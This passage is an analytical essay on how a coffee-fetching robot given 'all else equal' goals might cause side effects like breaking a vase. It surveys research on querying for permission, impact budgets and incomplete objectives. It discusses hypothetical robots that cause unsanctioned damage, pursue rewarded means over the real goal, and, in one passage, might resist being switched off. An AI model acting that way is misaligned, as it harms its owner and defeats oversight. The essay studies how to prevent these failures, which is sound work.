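Bewley found a related problem in the case of a person who borrows against an uncertain income and may later be offered insurance. If she ignores that possibility when she decides how much to borrow, no amount of insurance will be a clear improvement when the offer comes, so she will refuse it out of inertia. If she had considered the possibility from the start, borrowing slightly more and buying some insurance would have been a clear gain, however unlikely the offer was. Inertia works best for options that are genuine surprises or that have little effect on the rest of a person's affairs.

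A robot can also escape the money pump without adopting the default rule. It could remember every option it has turned down and refuse anything that ranks below one of them. After giving up (coffee, intact), it would refuse the neighbour's exchange and keep the coffee. Gustafsson would object to this remedy because he holds that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach. Even if the remedy is rational, it protects the robot from exploitation without preventing the side effect, because the robot has already broken the vase when it refuses the exchange.

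Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proposes a choice rule meant to let an agent leave some outcomes unranked without being exploited. One commenter objected that, as he understood it, an agent following the rule somehow picks one of the unranked plans at the start and then acts as though its preferences were complete. He was concerned about whether people could switch such an agent off, and thought it might try to stop them from changing the outcome it had picked. If he was right, a robot with only the coffee goal might settle on the quick plan and then behave just like a robot that wanted the vase broken.

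### Asking which changes are allowed

The robot could also ask its owner about the vase before it acts. If v is equally likely to be 3 or −3, a robot that maximises average value and cannot ask will take the quick plan, which is worth 1. If it can ask, it will take the careful plan when the answer is 3 and the quick plan when the answer is −3. These outcomes are worth 3.9 and 1, an average of 2.45, so asking is worthwhile if the inconvenience to the owner is less than 1.45. The average rule therefore breaks the vase without asking only when asking is impossible or too inconvenient. In a real house, a robot might have hundreds of such questions, more than anyone would want to answer.

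Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, worked out which questions a robot would do best to ask its user. Their robot sorts the features of its surroundings into three groups: those it may change, those it must not change and those it has not been told about. It treats the unknown features as ones it must not change, and looks for the best plan within that limit. In their example, the robot must turn off a switch in an office. The shortest route would dirty a carpet, two others require moving a box and opening a door, and a longer one requires only opening the door. The user knows whether the boxes hold anything fragile, but the robot does not.

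The robot first works out which questions could affect its plans. It plans as if it were allowed to change everything, and finds that the best route crosses the carpet. It then plans as if the carpet were off limits, finds the next best route, and repeats this process until the routes involve no new objects. One box and one door are not in any of these routes, so the robot does not need to ask about them.

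Zhang and colleagues then suppose that the robot already has one permitted plan and may interrupt the user once, to ask about a limited number of features. For each possible set of questions, the robot finds the answers that would make it most regret not having asked a different set, and it asks the set with the smallest worst-case regret. In the calculation above, minimizing regret led the robot to break the vase, but here it determines only what the robot asks. The robot still changes nothing without permission, so a badly chosen question wastes the user's time but does not endanger the vase.

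They tested the method on 1,500 randomly generated layouts, each a six-by-six grid with ten carpets that the robot might not be allowed to cross. It found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, in less time. A simpler method that added questions greedily did almost as well when the robot could ask about only a few carpets. The gap between the two methods was widest when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant. The tests calculated regret for each set of questions and did not involve real users.

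Permission can be conditional. Zhang and colleagues consider a case where the robot may open a door but must close it by the end. Under their method, the robot asks whether it may cross the carpet rather than whether it may leave the door open, because closing the door takes only one extra step, while permission to cross the carpet could save more.

This rule resembles the default rule, but it forbids changes from the starting state, so if the cat breaks something, the rule counts that against the robot, as an impact measure with the same baseline would. The rule also applies throughout the plan, so it would forbid breaking the vase and then replacing it unless the user had agreed to that beforehand.

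Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, studied a robot that starts with no permitted way to reach its goal, like the coffee robot without the careful plan. Staying put would be safe but useless, so they require the robot to reach the goal and let it ask about one feature at a time. It tries to ask as few questions as possible. It stops when it has permission for a complete plan, or when the answers show that no permitted plan exists and it has told the user so.

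The order in which a robot asks its questions affects how many it needs. In one example, adapted here to use household objects instead of symbols, two routes both cross a rug, and then one passes a vase and the other a lamp. The robot thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it is allowed to change the rug, and a 60 per cent chance for each of the other two. If it asks about the rug first, it needs 1.7 questions on average, because a refusal rules out both routes at once. A robot that always asks about the most promising feature of the most promising route starts with the vase or the lamp, where permission is more likely, and needs 2.24 on average.

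Asking works only for side effects that the robot can foresee. Zhang and colleagues assume that the robot has a complete model of how its actions change the world, and a list of features that its user also understands. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) considers an agent that pushes a box across a rug without knowing that this will make the rug dirty. Such an agent would not ask about the rug, and a default rule would not stop it either, because in its model the rug stays clean.

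## Goals that cannot be reached without changing something else

The careful plan described so far changes nothing but the coffee, which no real plan can do. Making a cup of coffee uses beans, water and electricity, takes a few minutes and leaves wet grounds in the filter. These are forced changes, because every way of reaching the goal causes them. Breaking the vase was a forced change when the only route to the machine went past it, and so was spending money in the case of Russell's robot. Once the robot's description of the kitchen includes the bean jar, every coffee plan changes something besides the coffee.

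### A goal with nothing to compare

Add the jar to the running example, and record only whether it is full or a spoonful short. Suppose that in the robot's model the jar is short when there is coffee and full when there is none. Four outcomes are then possible:

- coffee, short jar, vase intact
- coffee, short jar, vase broken
- no coffee, full jar, vase intact
- no coffee, full jar, vase broken

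Wellman and Doyle's definition compares only outcomes with the same residual. Here, an outcome with coffee never has the same residual as one without it, because the jar always differs too. Since there are no pairs to check, coffee and "no coffee" both count as goals. Because they are opposites, neither is a strict goal.

This holds for any owner, even one who hates coffee, so a robot that learns only that coffee is a goal in this sense learns nothing about what she wants. Deriving preferences from the goal doesn't help, because the same restriction leaves every pair of different outcomes unranked.

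Wellman and Doyle call a framing "redundant" if the other variables completely determine one of its variables, as the jar determines the coffee here. They thought the most interesting framings pick out significant dimensions of value, but their definition of a goal does not exclude redundant framings. In a related result, Doyle and Wellman later proved that a comparison restricted to the outcomes an agent considers possible holds trivially if the restriction rules out every outcome on one side.

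The goal is empty only if making coffee and using up beans always go together. If the robot could also throw away a spoonful of beans, it could end up with no coffee, a spoonful missing from the jar and an intact vase. That outcome differs from the careful plan's outcome only in the coffee. Coffee can then be a strict goal again, because using the beans for coffee is better than wasting them. However, the robot has to choose between making coffee and keeping the beans, and the goal still does not rank those two options. A more detailed description would remove even the comparison with waste. If the residual includes what is in the cup, it already determines whether there is coffee, so the coffee cannot change while everything else stays the same.

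### Paralysis or licence

If coffee and doing nothing are unranked, the robot's behaviour depends entirely on its choice rule. The table assumes that the robot can waste beans, so coffee is still a strict goal.

| Plan | Outcome | Default rule | Undominated rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying put | no coffee, full jar, intact | allowed | allowed |
| Careful | coffee, short jar, intact | forbidden | allowed |
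| Quick | coffee, short jar, broken | forbidden | allowed |
| Smashing the vase and fetching nothing | no coffee, full jar, broken | forbidden | allowed |
| Throwing beans away | no coffee, short jar, intact | forbidden | forbidden |

The default rule keeps the vase safe by forbidding every plan except staying put. The undominated rule forbids only plans that waste beans, because the careful plan beats them. If the model includes no such plans, the undominated rule forbids nothing.

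Both rules did better before the model included the jar. The default rule picked out the careful plan, but only because the model allowed coffee to appear without using anything up. The undominated rule forbade smashing the vase and fetching nothing, because the quick plan led to the same broken vase with coffee as well. Now that the quick plan also uses beans, it no longer beats smashing the vase and fetching nothing, so the rule no longer forbids that plan.

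An ordinary owner who says "all else equal" does not mean that the beans must stay in the jar. But a robot that has only the formal goal needs some way to distinguish the beans from the vase, and the definition provides none.

### When the other change is the reason for the goal

People want coffee because of some of the changes it brings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody prefers coffee as such to tea as such. A consumer may prefer drinking coffee, while a merchant may prefer stocking it. Preferences between goods depend on what people can do with them, so whether someone prefers a batch of wood or a crate of bricks depends on whether they want warmth, a shelter or a sculpture. Economists have tried to account for this by combining preferences over goods with "household production functions", which describe what a household makes from the goods, but the encyclopedia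 notes that these functions are very difficult to determine.

Suppose the owner wants coffee because it makes her alert. For now, each outcome describes only whether she has coffee and whether she is alert, and leaves out the beans. If the robot does nothing, the outcome is (no coffee, drowsy). Ordinary coffee leads to (coffee, alert), and decaffeinated coffee leads to (coffee, drowsy). If she also likes the taste a little, coffee is a strict goal with alertness held equal. Decaffeinated coffee then ranks above doing nothing, while ordinary coffee is unranked against both because it changes her alertness. Under the default rule, the robot must therefore bring her decaffeinated coffee, which won't make her alert.

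The result is even worse if she slightly dislikes the taste of coffee. With alertness held equal, coffee gives her only an unpleasant drink, so "no coffee" becomes the strict goal, even though she would gladly drink a cup to wake up.

She could state her real aim instead. Wellman and Doyle suggest expressing goals in more fundamental terms, such as "I am dry" rather than a preference for wearing a raincoat in the rain. Her goal would then be "alert, all else equal". The robot no longer has a reason to bring decaffeinated coffee, but the coffee itself is now part of the residual, as her alertness was when the goal named coffee. Ordinary coffee changes both her alertness and whether she has coffee, so the goal does not rank bringing it above doing nothing.

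Naming both coffee and alertness as goals works if each is a goal when the other is held equal. Ordinary coffee then meets two goals that doing nothing fails, so it ranks above doing nothing. The robot also learns that alertness is welcome, and the vase is as well protected as before. But the owner may want to be alert so that she can finish a report, and want to finish the report so that she can go on holiday. She has to list every such consequence that the robot's model includes. If she dislikes the taste of coffee, listing it as a goal is also wrong, and she has to say instead that being alert is worth drinking it.

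A designer who turns such a list into a reward also risks making an agent that pursues the means and neglects the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which reaching the real goal earns a large reward M but then keeps the agent in another state for a very long time. The paper shows that if the designer mistakenly gives the means a reward of M/20, an agent maximising its average reward will stay at the means and never reach the goal. Similarly, a robot rewarded for both coffee and alertness might keep making coffee that nobody drinks. A ceteris paribus goal has no such numbers, so the danger arises only when someone adds them.

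### Leaving small changes out of the description

The simplest response to forced changes is not to record them. If the robot's outcomes include only the coffee and the vase, the default rule again selects the careful plan, as in the original example. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a general version of this in *What is ceteris paribus preference?* (1996). He thought that logicians had gone wrong by comparing entire possible worlds, and replaced these with alternatives that are complete only for the context. He counted a set of alternatives as complete in this sense if all its alternatives settle the same questions. At breakfast, the alternatives might all specify whether there is coffee and whether the vase is whole, but nothing about beans.

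Leaving the beans out of the robot's model assumes that they don't matter, which is correct only if the owner doesn't care about them. She probably wouldn't mind the robot using a spoonful, but would mind it using the whole jar. A robot with this model could empty the jar into the machine and, according to the model, change only the coffee. The vase is still as safe as in the original example, but nothing protects the beans.

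A threshold is better than leaving the beans out of the description entirely. The description could record only whether there are enough beans for tomorrow. One cup usually doesn't change that, so the robot can make coffee but may not empty the jar. When the jar is nearly empty, one more cup would cross the threshold, so the default rule forbids it. The owner may want the robot to stop then, particularly if a guest is coming, but she has to choose the threshold with such cases in mind.

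Small changes can also add up. If each trip to the machine leaves a scratch too faint for the robot's model to record, a thousand trips can wear through the varnish before the damage crosses a threshold that the model records.

### Comparing the most similar outcomes

The robot could instead keep the full description but no longer require an exact match. In *Pairwise Combinative Preferences*, Hansson (2001) recalls telling his wife that a round table would be better than a square one for their living room. He meant a round table that did not differ significantly from the square one in other ways, such as height, wood, finish and price. His remark was useful even though few shops sell two tables that differ only in shape.

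Hansson's 1996 paper gives this a formal structure. To compare two conditions, he lists pairs of alternatives, with one alternative in each pair for each condition. A "representation function" then selects the relevant pairs. The first condition is at least as good as the second if its alternative is at least as good as the other in every selected pair. Hansson suggests that the selection could depend on how similar the alternatives are. Wellman and Doyle had also mentioned a more general version of their theory that used a measure of distance between outcomes instead of separate variables.

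Suppose the function pairs each outcome without coffee with the most similar possible outcome that has coffee, where a missing spoonful of beans counts as a difference of 1 and a broken vase as 20. Apart from the coffee, the careful plan's outcome differs from doing nothing by 1, and the quick plan's outcome differs by 21. The function therefore pairs doing nothing with the careful plan's outcome, so coffee can count as a goal only if that outcome is at least as good as doing nothing. If it is strictly better, the default rule allows the careful plan and still forbids the quick one.

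This solves the problem of the beans, but it can fail when the only possible coffee comes with a broken vase. The quick plan's outcome is then the most similar one with coffee, however large the difference. If Anna has said that coffee is better, the robot will conclude that coffee is worth breaking the vase for. She could easily make that mistake, since she might not know that the route to the machine goes past her vase. The result also depends on which outcomes the model counts as possible. If they include coffee with an intact vase, even though the robot cannot reach that outcome today, the comparison uses it and the default rule keeps the robot where it is.

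Hansson's remark about the table suggests a safer version of the goal, which compares only alternatives that do not differ significantly. If a broken vase counts as a significant difference, this goal never ranks the quick plan above doing nothing, even when there is no other plan. A missing spoonful is insignificant, so the robot can still make ordinary coffee. This restraint depends on someone having decided which differences are significant.

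That decision is about value as much as physical likeness. Losing one page of a manuscript changes the contents of a house less than moving the sofa does, but the owner would care far more about the page. A similarity measure must account for value to protect the right things, but a measure that does so already contains much of the information that the bare goal lacked.

Similarity, unlike equality, also doesn't carry over from one comparison to the next. A floor may be nearly the same each day as it was the day before, yet be nothing like it was a year ago. Doyle and Wellman avoid this by requiring that "the same, other things equal" be an equivalence relation, so that two outcomes equivalent to a third are equivalent to each other. A robot that compares near matches needs some other limit on gradual damage.

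### Stating what the coffee is worth

The owner could also say directly that coffee is worth the beans. Doyle and Wellman's 1994 definition allows this, because it covers comparisons between two conditions as well as single goals. "Coffee over a spoonful of beans" means that having coffee but not the spoonful is at least as good as having the spoonful but not coffee, whenever the two outcomes are otherwise equivalent.

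This statement compares the outcomes that the coffee goal could not. When the vase is intact in both outcomes, coffee with fewer beans in the jar now ranks at least as high as no coffee with a full jar. If she strictly prefers the coffee, the careful plan ranks above staying put. The statement does not compare outcomes in which the vase differs, so the quick plan remains unranked against both the careful plan and staying put, and the default rule again allows only the careful plan.

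In practice the owner has to say whether the goal is worth all the forced changes together. Suppose she values coffee at 5, a spoonful of beans at 3, and the few minutes it takes to make the coffee at 3. She can truthfully say that she prefers coffee to the beans, and coffee to the minutes. But making the coffee uses up both, which are worth 6 together, so she would rather go without. The two separate statements therefore do not imply that she prefers coffee to the beans and minutes combined. Her statement also has to hold whatever else is true. If she is saving the last spoonful for a guest, "I prefer coffee to a spoonful of beans" is false unless she adds an exception.

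The robot might be able to work out the trade-off by imagining outcomes that cannot occur. Doyle and Wellman show how this can help with an example in which, all else equal, being taller is better and being thinner is better. Among the possible people, anyone short is also fat, and anyone fat is also short. The two preferences rank some of the other people, but they do not rank a short, fat person against any of them, because none of them is short or fat. Doyle and Wellman suggest including enough people, "real or fictitious", to connect them. A short, trim person, if there were one, would rank below a tall, trim person and above a short, fat one.

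The same method does not work for the coffee. We can add a fictitious outcome in which there is coffee and the jar is still full. If the owner prefers a full jar to a short one, this outcome ranks above the careful plan's outcome, because it has more beans, and above staying put, because it has coffee. But this doesn't show which of the two real outcomes is better. A fictitious outcome with wasted beans and no coffee doesn't show this either, because it ranks below both. In the height example, each step leads from better to worse, but when making coffee has to use up beans, one step is an improvement and the other a loss. Fictitious outcomes can therefore make coffee a strict goal again, but they don't give the robot a reason to make any.

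They also require the owner to judge outcomes she will never encounter. In the same paper, Doyle and Wellman say a practical system should not demand preferences over outcomes the agent considers impossible. A designer must decide which of these concerns matters more, but in either case the robot still needs to know how much other change the owner would accept to reach the goal.

Graphical languages for preferences have a similar gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, which are diagrams with a node for each variable. A table at each node ranks the variable's values, and the ranking may depend on other variables. For example, coffee might rank first in the morning and tea in the evening. Each table compares values with everything else held equal, so a table that ranks coffee first doesn't show whether coffee is worth a spoonful of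 beans. A CP-net that includes the vase must also have a table for it. If that table ranks an intact vase first, the table protects the vase and the coffee goal does not contribute.

TCP-nets extend CP-nets with statements that one variable is more important than another, which can depend on a third variable, such as whether a guest is coming. If coffee is more important than beans, an improvement in the coffee outweighs any loss of beans, all else equal. This ranks the careful plan above staying put without justifying a plan that breaks the vase. But it also ranks coffee with an empty jar above no coffee with a full one. An owner who would give up a spoonful of beans but not the whole jar has to split the beans into two variables, one for the first spoonful and one for the rest.

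### Allowing a budget of change

A budget would let the robot get the coffee as long as it does not change too much else. An itemised budget might allow one spoonful of beans, a cup of water and five minutes, with no breakages. This works much like a trade-off statement for the whole bundle, since it is sensible only if the owner thinks coffee is worth everything on the list. The owner does not need a common unit for comparing beans with minutes. Anything not on the list stays protected, so the vase is safe, but the robot will stop if getting the coffee requires a change nobody thought to list.

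A budget that limits only total change is easier to write, but the right limit is harder to choose. Suppose making coffee causes 4 units of change and breaking the vase causes another 5. With a budget below 4, the robot does nothing. With a budget of at least 4 but less than 9, it may take the careful plan, which spares the vase, but not the quick one, which breaks it. With 9 or more, it may take either. The designer needs a measure of change, as with an impact penalty, and has to know roughly how much change the task requires. If the robot has to break the vase to make coffee, any budget that lets it make coffee also allows that damage.

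Unlike a penalty, a budget also gives the robot no reason to use less than all of it. If the limit is two spoonfuls and the coffee takes one, the robot may spill the other. The period matters as well, because a separate budget for each cup lets scratches on the floor accumulate, while a yearly total does not.

### When everything draws on the same resource

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a world in which forced changes can affect everything a robot's owner values. The world's state is a list of L attributes, and the owner always wants more of each. A shared constraint limits how much she can have in total, so once the resource is used up, raising one attribute means lowering another. The robot's objective includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to increase that objective.

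Suppose a household has ten units of money to divide between coffee and upkeep. The owner's satisfaction is √x + √y, where x is spending on coffee and y is spending on upkeep, so each extra unit spent on either adds less satisfaction than the last. She starts with one unit on coffee and nine on upkeep, for a satisfaction of 4. A robot told only to increase coffee moves money from upkeep to coffee. Her satisfaction rises to about 4.47 when the money is evenly split, then falls to about 3.16 when upkeep gets nothing.

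Their first theorem covers the endpoint. If the robot's objective always increases with the attributes it mentions, and the world settles into some final state, then every attribute the objective leaves out ends at its lowest possible value. This need not be bad, because the lowest value might be quite tolerable. A second theorem gives the conditions under which the owner eventually ends up below any level of satisfaction one cares to name. Two things have to be true:

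- For every level of satisfaction, the set of feasible states at or above that level is compact. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one attribute that the objective leaves out can fall low enough.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this guarantee holds for every incomplete objective of the kind they consider if and only if the first condition is met. In the household example, upkeep cannot fall below zero, so the damage stops at 3.16.

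These theorems do not apply directly to an order for one cup of coffee, because they assume an objective that keeps increasing with the amount of coffee, and the order is complete after one cup. They also assume that the robot is indifferent to whatever the objective leaves out, whereas a ceteris paribus goal does not rank outcomes that differ in those things. The theorems are a warning about what can happen when a designer turns a partial list of goals into something to maximise.

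Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then consider a robot that must keep every attribute its objective doesn't mention exactly at its starting value. The objective gives the owner's true satisfaction for any values of the mentioned attributes, with the others at their starting values, so any increase in the objective is an equal increase in her satisfaction. A ceteris paribus goal compares outcomes that differ only in the mentioned attributes, and this constraint allows the robot to bring about only such outcomes.

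In the published NeurIPS (2020) reviews of the paper, one reviewer called this result "more a definition than a theorem". Another objected that holding things constant can be undesirable even when it is possible. If a tree is growing in the garden and the objective does not mention its height, the robot has to keep cutting it back. An impact measure with a starting-state baseline has the same fault. The default rule avoids this fault because the tree would grow even if the robot did nothing.

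The dilemma of forced changes also arises in this model. Suppose the robot's objective includes only coffee, and the household is already spending all ten units. More coffee would require less upkeep, which the rule forbids, so the robot can do nothing. If two units were unspent, it could put them towards coffee, but then it would have to stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover how much the owner gains, and she gains nothing if the household has no money to spare.

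If the objective mentions both coffee and upkeep, the robot can move money between them until the split is even, which is the best possible result. The owner has then told the robot how much she values each relative to the other, as she did when she stated the price of coffee in beans. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend this to any number of attributes. In each round, the owner tells the robot to trade between two attributes, the one where an extra unit of the resource would satisfy her most and the one where it would satisfy her least, while everything else stays fixed. If her satisfaction function and the constraint are smooth and regular enough, repeated rounds lead to the best achievable state.

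They also prove a result that supports a small budget of change. If the robot's objective includes the attributes on which a unit of the resource currently does the owner the most good, and the robot wastes nothing, then small enough changes that improve its objective leave her better off overall, even if other attributes get worse. In the household example, she starts with little coffee, so moving money to coffee helps at first, and she stays above her original satisfaction until the robot has moved eight units. If she had started with nine units on coffee and one on upkeep, moving even a little more to coffee would have made her worse off.

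A budget is therefore safe only if the owner has asked for something she values more, at that moment, than what the robot will use up. The reviewer who raised the tree pointed out that identifying such attributes requires knowing her true preferences, and that a designer who knew them could simply make them the robot's objective. This is a fair criticism of the general method, but acting on a single request requires less knowledge of her preferences. By Russell's reasoning about requests, Anna's order for coffee is evidence that she accepts the losses she knows about, such as the beans, but not that she would accept losing a vase she doesn't know is in the way.

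## Which other things are held equal

Adding a bean jar to the robot's model made a useful goal empty, although nothing in the kitchen had changed. Leaving something out of the model can matter just as much. If the model records only whether there is coffee, the careful and quick plans lead to the same outcome, which ranks above staying put. The default rule then allows either plan, and the robot cannot tell which one breaks the vase.

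This model breaks Wellman and Doyle's rule that outcomes must include everything the agent cares about and might affect. But we cannot find this fault using their definition of a framing, because a framing only describes the outcomes already in a model, and this model's outcomes do not distinguish an intact vase from a broken one.

A model can also record too much. If it tracks every speck of dust in the kitchen, the robot changes something on either route, so the default rule keeps the robot where it is, as it did once the model included the beans.

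### When wearing a raincoat becomes a goal

Two descriptions can lead to different goals even when they record the same facts. Wellman and Doyle's example has three independent facts: whether a man is wearing a raincoat, whether he is out in the rain, and whether his dog has fleas. All else equal, he would rather be out of the rain, and he would rather his dog not have fleas. He prefers to wear a raincoat in the rain and to go without one otherwise.

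If the framing has one variable for each fact, staying out of the rain and having a dog without fleas are both goals. Neither wearing a raincoat nor going without one is a goal, because wearing one is better in the rain and worse when there is no rain.

Now replace the rain variable with two others: "raincoat but no rain" and "neither raincoat nor rain". Leaving the fleas aside, the four situations look like this:

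| Situation | Raincoat | Raincoat but no rain | Neither raincoat nor rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the rain with a raincoat | yes | no | no |
| In the rain without one | no | no | no |
| No rain, with a raincoat | yes | yes | no |
| No rain, without one | no | no | yes |

The new variables still identify every outcome. But we can compare wearing a raincoat with not wearing one only when the last two columns match, and they match only in the rain. The man prefers the raincoat in every remaining comparison, so wearing one is now a strict goal, even though his preferences haven't changed.

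The trick also works in reverse. With the variables "raincoat in the rain" and "rain but no raincoat", only situations without rain can be compared, so going without a raincoat becomes the strict goal.

Wellman and Doyle's Proposition 2 makes this general. Take an exact framing, in which every combination of values is possible, and a condition such that neither it nor its opposite is a strict goal. Then one of two things is true:

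- The condition makes no difference to preference in any framing.
- Some framing makes the condition a strict goal, and another makes its opposite a strict goal. Neither framing is redundant.

We can build such a framing whenever some outcome with the condition is better than some outcome without it. We give these two outcomes the same residual and every other outcome a residual of its own, which leaves only that pair to compare.

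As printed, the proposition requires only "some framing" at the start, but it needs an exact one. The bean jar example, without the vase, shows why. When the framing lists the jar, neither coffee nor its absence is a strict goal. Yet if the owner prefers coffee with a partly empty jar to no coffee with a full one, no framing can make "no coffee" a strict goal, because those are the only two outcomes to compare.

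Restricting which outcomes count has a similar effect. Doyle and Wellman later proved that if neither a condition nor its opposite is a goal, one restriction makes the condition a strict goal and another makes its opposite a strict goal. For example, wearing a raincoat becomes a goal if we consider only rainy situations, and not wearing one becomes a goal if we consider only dry ones.

Wellman and Doyle suggest ways to make goals less sensitive to the framing. The man could build the exception into his goal, as in "if I am out in the rain, I am wearing a raincoat", or state the goal only for rainy situations. These fixes work because he knows the rain matters. To protect her vase in the same way, the coffee drinker would have to know it was at risk.

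### A description in which breaking the vase changes nothing

Proposition 2 does not cover the coffee goal, because coffee is already a strict goal in the original framing. Wellman and Doyle thought such goals were secure, remarking that a goal in an exact framing is a goal in all framings. The coffee and the vase are a counterexample to this remark.

We can replace the vase variable with a new one that is true if the kitchen contains either coffee or an intact vase, but not both.

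| Plan | Outcome | Vase intact | Exactly one of coffee and intact vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying put | no coffee, intact | yes | yes |
| Careful | coffee, intact | yes | no |
| Quick | coffee, broken | no | yes |
| None | no coffee, broken | no | no |

Together with the coffee variable, the new variable distinguishes all four outcomes, and every combination of values is possible. But the new variable has the same value under the quick plan as under staying put, so a robot that reads "prefer coffee, all else equal" in this framing will rank the quick plan above staying put. It will not rank the careful plan against staying put, because getting coffee while sparing the vase changes the new variable. In this framing, the careful plan has a side effect and the quick plan has none, so the default rule requires the robot to break the vase.

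Anna prefers coffee when the vase is in the same state in both outcomes. But she would rather have an intact vase and no coffee than coffee and a broken vase, so coffee is not a goal for her in the new framing. Her request is therefore true in her own description of the kitchen but false in the robot's. Wellman and Doyle proved in their Proposition 1 that a goal carries over to a second framing if any two outcomes that share a residual there also share one in the first, but the new framing does not meet this condition.

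With the default rule, the same goal in the same kitchen can therefore lead to any of the robot's plans:

| What the model records besides coffee | Plans that the default rule allows |
|---|---|
| Nothing | careful or quick |
| Whether the vase is intact | careful |
| Whether there is exactly one of coffee and an intact vase | quick |
| Whether the vase is intact, and where every speck of dust lies | staying put |

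The variable that leads to the quick plan looks contrived, and a designer would want to exclude it. Logic alone doesn't justify excluding it, because someone who started with the new variable could define "intact" from it and the coffee, just as the new variable is defined from "intact" and the coffee. A physical test works better, because a person can check whether the vase is intact without looking for a cup, but has to look for both to check the new variable. The designer could therefore allow only variables that describe one object, but this would also exclude some things that people care about, such as whether a child's medicine is out of her reach.

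### Equal, listed or normal

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the interpretation of "all else being equal" the core problem of ceteris paribus preference. It gives the example of a man who prefers red wine to white, all else equal, but not if only the red is poisoned. Logicians have proposed several ways to decide which differences count.

Doyle and Wellman's 1994 theory defines sameness separately, using what they call a contextual equivalence. For each set of conditions being compared, it sorts the outcomes into groups, and the preference applies only within a group. If every outcome is in its own group, there is nothing to compare and the goal is empty. If all outcomes are in one group, every outcome with coffee must rank above every outcome without it, which is the blunt reading that fails as soon as there are two goals.

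A contextual equivalence holds a vase's condition equal if it puts intact and broken vases in different equivalence classes. These classes can change with the question, so an owner might hold the vase's condition equal when she compares drinks but not when she compares ornaments. The theory allows any of these choices and does not specify which to make.

Van Benthem and colleagues include a list of statements to hold equal in the preference itself. Two outcomes are comparable only if each statement in the list is true in both or false in both, so adding statements can remove comparisons but never add any.

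A robot using such a list considers only changes to the listed facts. If the list omits the vase, the coffee goal ranks coffee with a broken vase above no coffee with an intact one, which does not match Anna's preferences. Listing "the vase is intact" prevents this. But if the list also includes the contrived statement from the previous example, no outcome with coffee agrees with an outcome without coffee on both statements, and the goal is empty again.

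Sometimes the subject determines which things are held equal. Van Benthem and colleagues show that their logic exactly fits a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player of a game can do better by changing only her own strategy. For each player, the things held equal are the other players' strategies. A kitchen has no rules of play from which a designer could work out what to hold equal.

The list also matters when a robot combines preferences. If Anna prefers coffee to tea and tea to water, the robot might conclude that she prefers coffee to water. Van Benthem and colleagues show that this inference can fail if the things held equal change from one comparison to the next. Liu argues in *New Logical Perspectives on Ceteris Paribus Preference* that these "flat sets" of things held equal need a richer structure. A flat set gives a vase and a speck of dust the same importance.

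Boutilier, in *A Modal Characterization of Defeasible Deontic Conditionals and Conditional Goals*, objected that Wellman and Doyle's goals are too strong, because very few conditions make an agent better off no matter what else is true. Even "Thou shalt not kill" usually has exceptions, such as self-defence. Boutilier's agent ranks possible situations by how good they are and, separately, by how normal they are. It works out what is normally true given what it knows, then looks for the best situations in which all of that holds. For example, an agent that sees clouds and expects rain acquires the goal of having its umbrella. Doyle and Wellman described this approach as preference "all else being normal".

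Van Benthem and colleagues give a simple version, in which coffee is better if every normal outcome with coffee is at least as good as every normal outcome without it. If the vase is intact in every normal outcome, this goal ranks the careful plan above staying put and leaves the quick plan unranked, so the default rule protects the vase. The careful plan can rank above staying put even though it uses beans, because a jar that is a spoonful short is as normal as a full one.

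However, this reading picks out unusual changes rather than harmful ones. If the robot scratches the floor every day, scratches become normal. In a house where vases often break, a broken vase might count as normal too, and the goal would then rank the quick plan above staying put. Van Benthem and colleagues leave the choice of normal conditions to the person who builds the model.

Boutilier's own system also needs a ranking of situations by how good they are, and an owner who mentions only coffee leaves most of that ranking unspecified. One method he describes for completing the ranking is System Z, devised by computer scientist Judea Pearl, which ranks every situation as high as the stated preferences allow. Given only a preference for coffee, it puts all situations with coffee on the top level, whether the vase is intact or broken. Scoring coffee as 1 and no coffee as 0 gives the same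 ranking, so System Z does not protect the vase.

Boutilier also considers which known facts an agent should treat as fixed. In his example, a robot controls an office thermostat, which is set high although the user probably wants it low. If the robot considered only situations consistent with everything it knew, it would conclude that the thermostat should stay high. Boutilier therefore has the robot hold fixed only the facts it cannot influence. This makes sense for the thermostat, but a robot can also influence whether a vase breaks, so it would not hold the vase's condition fixed either.

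### Models learned from data

*An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, a 2022 position paper by Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, considers planners that learn their models from data. In traditional planning, people usually develop the model and the goal together, so they know which variables the model contains, and the goal covers exactly the ones that should change or stay the same. A person who gives a goal to a planner with a learned model may not know what the model contains.

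The paper describes six situations in which people might leave something out of a goal. It deals with ordinary planning goals, which protect only what they mention. A ceteris paribus goal with the default rule would do better in some of these situations. The table assumes that the model includes the vase and predicts the breakage correctly, except where stated, and that the careful plan changes nothing else in the model.

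| Why the goal is incomplete | Does the default rule still protect the vase? |
|---|---|
| The person does not realise that the robot could break the vase | yes |
| The person misunderstands what a variable refers to | yes, but the robot may fetch the wrong thing |
| The person does not know that the model has a variable for the vase | yes |
| The model has no variable for the vase | no |
| The model wrongly treats the breakage as impossible | no |
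| The person expects the robot to use common sense | yes, but it protects trivial things just as strictly |

This is an advantage because the owner does not have to think of the vase or know how the model represents it. Klassen and his co-authors expect that some learned models will have very large vocabularies, which could reveal side effects that nobody had considered. But each extra variable is also another reason the default rule might forbid a plan.

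A planner could instead minimise the number of variables it changes, so it could still act when some change is unavoidable. This count also depends on how the world is described, much as impact measures depend on their variables or auxiliary goals. A broken vase counts as one change if a single variable records it, but as many changes if each piece has its own variable.

The paper also describes a more selective method, which protects the ability of others to reach their goals. In its example, a robot truck leaks oil on the way to a factory and blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. The truck can do better by cleaning up some of the oil. The planner can find this solution only because the researchers wrote variables for oil and its effects into the model by hand. The paper therefore urges researchers to develop models that learn more of an action's effects than a particular task requires.

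### What people take for granted

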